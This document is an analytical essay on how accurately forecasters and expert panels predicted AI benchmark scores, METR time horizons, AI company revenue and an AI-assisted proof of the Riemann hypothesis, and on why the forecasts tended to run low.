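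Another contest, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus, had more mixed results. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. The crowd had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of those other measures are poor gauges of AI progress. The computing questions, for example, partly tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

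Forecasters sometimes expected too much of AI, even on tests. Metaculus users answering elifland (2022), *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score*, predicted a best score of 80.6 on the hard questions in QuALITY by January 2025, but the result was 69.7.

By 2025 some forecasters had largely corrected for the earlier misses. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, forecast the state of AI at the end of that year.

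| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
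| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A forecast of no change would have been less accurate than the median forecast on every line except the last. The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because a new OpenAI model raised the record to 24% around the time people were answering. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Two members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, did worst at forecasting RE-Bench because they expected faster progress than occurred.

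The large errors were underestimates. On Cybench, many forecasters cited the test's difficulty and did not extrapolate from its past trend. They mostly assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' potential to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

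### The panel's forecast for long software tasks

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and members of the public. One question uses a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a given level. At 80% reliability, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on 20 April 2026.

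The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median, with almost eight months to go, and 18 minutes below the experts'.

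These medians were well above the no-change forecast of 1.5 hours. They correspond almost exactly to a slow trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days over the long run and about 135 days in 2025. Those figures are for 50% reliability, but if the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, the 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year give

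1.5 × 2^(255/210) ≈ 3.5 hours,

1.5 × 2^(255/135) ≈ 5.6 hours.

The panel's forecast was therefore too low mainly because it matched the long-run rate and not the recent one.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update adds much longer tasks and still shows exponential improvement on some abilities. Growth from the May figure at either of Greenblatt's rates would have taken the record to between 6 and 8.5 hours by 20 November, well above all three medians. The update also supports caution about other kinds of work, because when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

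The panel seems to assume a sharp slowdown in later years. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 takes about 1.2 doublings, or roughly one every three years. Even the long-run trend is one every seven months. Expecting some slowdown over several years is reasonable, but this is a large one for a trend that had shown no sign of slowing.

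The error in such a forecast depends partly on how AI performance is measured. METR (2026) warned in March that none of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone could shift an estimate by a factor of two either way. Fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double the 80% time horizon of recent models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times change by less than 10% whatever assumptions are used about how long people take, but that individual time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Forecasts of the growth rate are therefore easier to check than forecasts of the level on a given date, which is what the panel was asked for.

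Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range could overstate later growth, so forecasters had a legitimate reason to expect a slowdown, but the results from 2026 so far don't show one.

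On average, panel members have raised their estimates of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much, as it should have if their first ratings were too close to the status quo. Most individuals changed their ratings little, however, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

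The experts expect driverless taxis to spread faster than the trend. The panel asked what share of American ride-hailing trips such taxis would provide in 2027. The latest figure at the time was 0.27%, for the end of 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2%. The median expert said 7.3%, which requires the share to triple every year.

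### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000. The experts' median estimates in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, when a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

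Fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

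The panel's 10% forecast for 2027 will still probably score well. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which according to Mayland requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the proof still lacks a full explanation for human readers and recognition from the Clay Institute. The institute has awarded the prize for only one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, and did so more than seven years after the proof was published.

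It is therefore hard to tell how surprised the panel should be. A 20% forecast could come from someone who gave a proof in time a 30% chance and the Clay Institute a two-thirds chance of then recognising it by 2030. It could also come from someone who ignored the rules and thought a proof unlikely. Mayland read the rules closely and gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He considered whether the head of Google DeepMind was hyping his company when he said in January 2025 that it might be within a year and a half of solving one of the problems, but still relied largely on that statement.

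Many of the lower forecasts came from base rates. One solution in 25 years implies a chance of 1 − e^(−5/25), or about 18%, of another in any five years, with or without AI. Mayland thought the count should start earlier, because the problems are on average about a century old. Seven problems over a hundred years give one solution in 700 problem-years, so the chance of solving one of the remaining six in five years, or 30 problem-years, is about 4%. The panel's 20% is close to the 18% estimate, so the median expert seems to have added little for AI to the rate at which mathematicians had been solving these problems without it. Forecasters who gave low chances also argued that current AI models could not produce new concepts, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

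The same events can resolve differently worded questions differently. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work on its own and a paper to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof would not count because he guided the search. The median date given by the question's 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### A trend forecast that was still too low

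Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long worked on AI forecasts, finished third of 421 people in the 2025 survey. On 14 January 2026 she forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. Because recent growth looked faster, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

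In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The measured record was still only half her median of 24 hours, but it had risen from 5 hours in seven weeks. That was more than a third of the increase she had forecast, and more than half of the doublings. Growth from 12 hours at the old rate would give about 35 hours by December, and a doubling every four months would give nearly 80.

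The 12-hour estimate had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so she also considered other evidence. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she counted 19 tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Other agents had built working web browsers and compilers, which would take a person weeks. She now guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

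Cotra followed the trend method, but her range was too narrow. Her 80th percentile was only 1.7 times her median, while METR's task selection alone could shift a measurement by a factor of two. A wider range would have been more accurate even if her median had stayed at 24 hours.

She also gave a reason the trend might steepen. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several workers, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller tasks. Once agents can reliably manage tasks of a week or two and keep good records for one another, they may be able to work on projects of almost any length. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without an equally large change in the agents. Nobody could have found this in the past record, because the tasks in it were too short.

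### Why the forecasts were low

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster stayed too close to predicting no change or extended the wrong trend, or because progress sped up in a way no earlier trend showed. Comparing each forecast with the alternatives available at the time helps to distinguish these causes.

| Forecast | No change | Trend at the time | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
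| AI companies' revenue rate, end of 2025 | $4.7 billion | $13 to $19 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.5 to 5.6 hours | 3.4 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | 5 hours | Just under 20 hours | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February |

*The revenue trend is growth of two to three times a year from an updated starting figure of $6.4 billion.*

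**Too much weight on no change** would put the median between the first two columns, where none of these three forecasts clearly falls. This explanation fits better with the forecasters who called Cybench hard without looking at its trend, the experts who expected an eight-hour horizon only by 2030, and the superforecasters' 2.3% for olympiad gold, for which there was almost no trend to extend. It can't be a general habit, because the same superforecasters expected far too much of carbon capture. Something about AI seems to have made them cautious, perhaps the memory of earlier AI predictions that failed, though we can't tell the cause from the scores alone.

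The panel's forecast of 3.5 hours matched the old doubling time, so the best explanation is that the panel extrapolated the wrong trend. Using the most recent rate is also risky, because forecasters who expect acceleration can overshoot. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability by August 2025, and they did not come close. A forecaster who is unsure which rate will hold can calculate both and give a range that covers them.

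The most likely explanation for Cotra's miss, and for much of the revenue miss, is that progress sped up in a way no trend had shown. The step from 5 to 12 hours took about two and a half months, a doubling roughly every two months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that the next step, to the Mythos preview, was about 2.9 doublings in two months, which would put that model's 50% horizon at 87 hours. But that estimate converts a different score into hours, and METR's own 80% figure roughly doubled, from 1.5 hours to 3.1. A single doubling is within the measurement error, so the size of the spring acceleration is uncertain.

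These explanations call for different corrections. A forecaster who gave too much weight to no change should start from the trend instead, and one who used an old rate of progress should check it against a recent one. If progress sped up without warning, choosing a better trend would not have helped, and the forecaster should have given more probability to faster progress.

### How much so few questions can show

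The tournament's four AI results appear to count strongly against the superforecasters. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 on the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts.

But the results were not independent, because better language models raised scores on all four. If olympiad gold could only come with the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold alone, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The likelihood ratio would then be only 3.7. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI tests should now be 79% to 98% confident that the experts are the better guide, probably nearer the lower end.

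The same problem affects any average over related questions. If n errors have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, the average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four questions and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.3. Steinhardt's contests and the Metaculus tournament add less than their size suggests too, since they covered many of the same tests in the same few years.

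These results are good evidence that "no change" was a poor forecast for AI's scores on automatically marked tests between 2021 and 2026, and that people who relied on general forecasting skill were slow to adjust. They are much weaker evidence about anything else. The tests measure abilities that companies can train for directly, and METR's staff found AI far less capable where success depends on judgement. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions and their views of long-run risks were also all close to zero.

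More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by 9, while a no would multiply the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91).
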